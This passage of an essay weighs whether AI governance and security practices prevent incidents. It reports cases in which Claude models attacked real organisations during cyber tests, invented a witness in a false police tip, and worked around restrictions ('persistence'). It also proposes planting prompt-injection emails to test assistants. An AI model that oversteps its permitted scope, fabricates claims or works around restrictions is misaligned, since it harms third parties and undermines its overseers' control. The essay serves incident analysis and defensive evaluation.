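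At the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that it was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, and that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. A more skilled team following the same standard would still have connected the model, so preventing the incident required someone with the authority to change the standard, as the institute later did. Listing all of these incidents as "model attacked outside systems during a test" would hide the differences that matter most for prevention.

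### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In the hacking cases, Anthropic had notified its partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents.

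Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but luck was part of the reason. The police website's records marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective, and Anthropic had no control over that.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most of the behaviours in the same report were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because there was no clear restriction to work around. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. The model invented a witness, and the people who wrote its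 instructions hadn't clearly prohibited it from doing so.

More technical skill could probably have prevented the tip. An engineer could have given the model saved copies of the pages or blocked it from submitting anything to a live site, and neither measure seems to need a senior executive. But finding the tip sooner would have required someone to decide that this sort of routine work deserved close monitoring, and to pay for it. The nine days before the police heard about the tip look even more like a management matter, since engineers don't usually decide when a company contacts the police.

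### The hiring chatbot at McDonald's

Most companies that use AI don't train models or test how well the models can hack. McDonald's restaurants, for example, use a recruitment site called McHire, where a chatbot from the software company Paradox.ai talks to job applicants. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025), the security researcher Ian Carroll describes getting into the site's administration pages with a colleague, Sam Curry, within a few hours.

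The researchers tried "123456" as both username and password, which opened an old test account. They found that by changing a number in a web request, they could see another applicant's contact details and chat. The numbers ran up to about 64 million. Paradox fixed both problems within about a day of hearing about them, and said that the researchers had viewed the details of only five applicants.

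Nobody had to fool the chatbot. The second flaw was an engineering fault, because the software didn't check whether people were allowed to see the records they asked for. A better programmer could have fixed that without anyone's permission. Checking the test account was also nobody's job. Paradox said that nobody had logged into it since 2019 and that it should have been closed.

McDonald's could have obtained Paradox's security certificate without learning about the password. In *Poor Passwords Tattle on AI Hiring Bot Maker Paradox.ai* (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs reports that Paradox passed an ISO 27001 audit in 2019 and that its yearly penetration tests had missed the account. Paradox told Krebs that it did not hold its contractors to its own security standards at the time of the audit.

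| Incident | Model behaviour | Engineering fault | Organisational failure | Would more skill alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in hacking tests | Discounted signs that its targets were real, or attacked anyway | Open internet connection | Nobody checked the connection, and the security push left out outside tests | Probably not |
| False police tip | Invented a witness | Instructions allowed forms on live sites | 72 days to find it and nine more to report it | The tip, probably; the delay, no |
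| McHire | None | Site showed applicants' records without checking permission | Nobody closed an unused account | Only in part |

These cases are a fair argument for giving every check an owner. They can't show that companies which do so have fewer incidents, because a company whose check worked has no incident to report. The cases also come from organisations that looked for problems or had researchers do it for them, and some break-ins go unnoticed. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs.

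### What the breach surveys found

Surveys cover many more organisations. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which the Ponemon Institute researched, is the best-known source of figures on AI. The institute interviewed people at 600 organisations around the world that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The main results on AI were:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
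| Attacks on AI | 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application |
| Access controls | 97% of that 13% lacked proper access controls for AI |
| Governance policy | 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one |
| Checks on unapproved AI | Of those with a policy, 34% regularly looked for AI that staff used without approval |
| Breaches through unapproved AI | 20% had one |
| Cost | Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average where unapproved AI use was high than where it was low or absent |

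The 97% figure doesn't by itself show that access controls work, because the study doesn't report how many unharmed companies lacked the same controls. If 97% of them did too, the figure would be no evidence that the controls help, but if only 30% did, it would be strong evidence. The figure is also based on only about 78 organisations (13% of 600), and every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind. IBM sells AI governance and security software, so it has a reason to present the figure as a warning.

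The result on checks is more informative because it doesn't depend on a comparison with unharmed companies. About two-thirds of the organisations with a policy didn't regularly check whether staff followed one of its more obvious rules, which supports the paperwork objection.

The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* avoids IBM's main problem by using a random sample that includes organisations without a breach. It covered 2,180 businesses, of which 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, rising to 74% among large businesses. Only 27% of all businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38% in 2021. These headline figures cover cyber security in general, so they can't show whether a policy on AI protects an AI system.

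Large businesses are more likely than small ones to make a director responsible for security. They are also more likely to report attacks, probably because they are more rewarding targets and have more people watching for attacks. Simply comparing businesses with and without such a director could therefore mislead someone into concluding that directors attract hackers.

### Why better management can look worse

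Size and money are among the things that can distort these comparisons. A company that can afford an AI governance team can usually also afford better engineers and newer software. If it has fewer breaches, the reason may be its engineers rather than its governance team.

Breaches can also come before the security measures they appear to follow. Companies often appoint a security executive or write a policy because they have just had a breach, and a survey taken the following month would show both the policy and the breach.

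Detection is probably the worst problem. Imagine 100 companies with an AI policy and 100 without, where 20 in each group suffer a successful attack. The companies with a policy keep good logs, so 15 of the 20 notice the attack. In the other group, only five do. The survey would show three times as many breaches among the companies with a policy, even though the policy had not affected the attacks.

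The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches, and a company that had never searched would report none. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. While assembling files for METR, the company came across some runs that the first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

Research on boards also leaves open whether putting an expert on one would make a given company safer. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach. The link came mainly from young committees and faded as they became established. It is more plausible that companies set up committees when they were already in trouble, or that the committees uncovered hidden breaches,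 than that new committees were bad at their job. By contrast, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team reported fewer breaches.

### What older cybersecurity research found

The most useful study for this question, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. It separated hospitals that put security measures into practice from those that adopted them for show. Buying more security technology didn't reduce breaches by itself, and it worked less well in hospitals that adopted measures for show.

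That supports both the organisational view and the paperwork objection, since the way a hospital is run seems to determine whether its technology helps. But the researchers inferred which hospitals were acting for show from traits such as size, age and ownership, without observing whether anyone ignored a policy. Those traits could affect breaches in other ways.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that security spending before a failure was associated with fewer later failures than spending after one. The benefit was weaker when the spending was externally required. If the same is true of AI, rules such as the EU AI Act may achieve less than the results of organisations that invest voluntarily would suggest.

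Basic technical controls have the most encouraging record. Cyber Essentials is a UK certificate for five of them: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But companies choose whether to apply, and careful ones are probably more likely to do so, so the controls probably don't explain the whole difference. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examines 200 known vulnerabilities and concludes that the controls would fully or partly deal with almost all of them. This result doesn't depend on which companies apply, but it is a prediction of what the controls should do rather than a count of actual attacks.

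Insurers can compare what customers say about their security with the insurance claims they later make, as the insurance broker Marsh McLennan did in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Hardening, which means switching off unneeded features and replacing unsafe default settings, had the strongest link with fewer incidents. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped noticeably only when companies applied it to all important systems. Applying it to only some of them may satisfy a questionnaire, but an attacker can still get in through a login that lacks it.

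Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) studied privacy seals on websites and found that sites with one well-known seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from it. A stricter seal didn't have this problem. ISO certificates are probably closer to the stricter seal because they require an audit. But an AI certificate that a company could earn by filling in a form would, if anything, be a reason to trust the company less.

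Nearly every scheme requires phishing training, and a randomised experiment has tested how well it works. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them fake phishing emails over eight months. Trained staff fell for the emails less often than untrained staff, but by less than two percentage points. Many organisations had used this training for years because it seemed obvious that it would work. The result is also a warning for the refund shop, which relies on trained staff to notice when an injected claim reaches their approval screen.

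### How much of this applies to AI?

The older findings should carry over well to the ordinary parts of an AI system. A Cyber Essentials assessor would object to the password "123456" whether the account belonged to a chatbot or a stock database. In the hacking tests, the Claude models got into real companies mainly through weak passwords and other basic flaws, so better basic security might have stopped them.

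Prompt injection is a harder case because much of the benefit of basic controls comes from installing suppliers' fixes, and no complete fix for prompt injection exists. AI systems also change faster than a hospital's systems did in 2010, when a yearly review was still useful. And the older studies did not involve company software that fabricated information or attacked outsiders on its own initiative. Evidence about limiting permissions probably still applies to a model that behaves this way, but evidence about filtering out known attacks is less likely to.

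Statistics may never show whether risk management makes frontier AI companies more secure, because there are only a handful of these companies and a theft of a leading model's weights might happen once or not at all. Five years without a publicly known theft could mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried hard, or that a thief avoided detection.

For everyone else, there is not yet enough evidence to show whether a named owner, a risk register or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reduces the number of successful attacks on AI systems, or by how much. Nor is there enough to separate the effect of these practices from the effect of the better engineering that often comes with them, so a company that does all of this well may have no way to tell which part was worth the money.

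Insurers could find out some of this by asking customers who owns their AI risks and comparing the answers with later claims. The exemption for older systems in the EU's high-risk rules will also allow a rough comparison between exempt and covered systems, although suppliers who hurry to beat the start date may differ from those who don't.

A company with ten AI assistants could learn something sooner by introducing named owners and repeated testing in two departments at a time, in random order. Each month, it would send every assistant an email containing the same hidden instructions and count how often the assistants followed them, before and after the new practices began. Because the company plants the attacks itself, it wouldn't have to wait for real ones, which are rare and may go unnoticed. Ten assistants are too few to detect a small effect, but several companies could run the same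 trial and combine their results. Planted emails can't show how well the practices protect against new kinds of attack.
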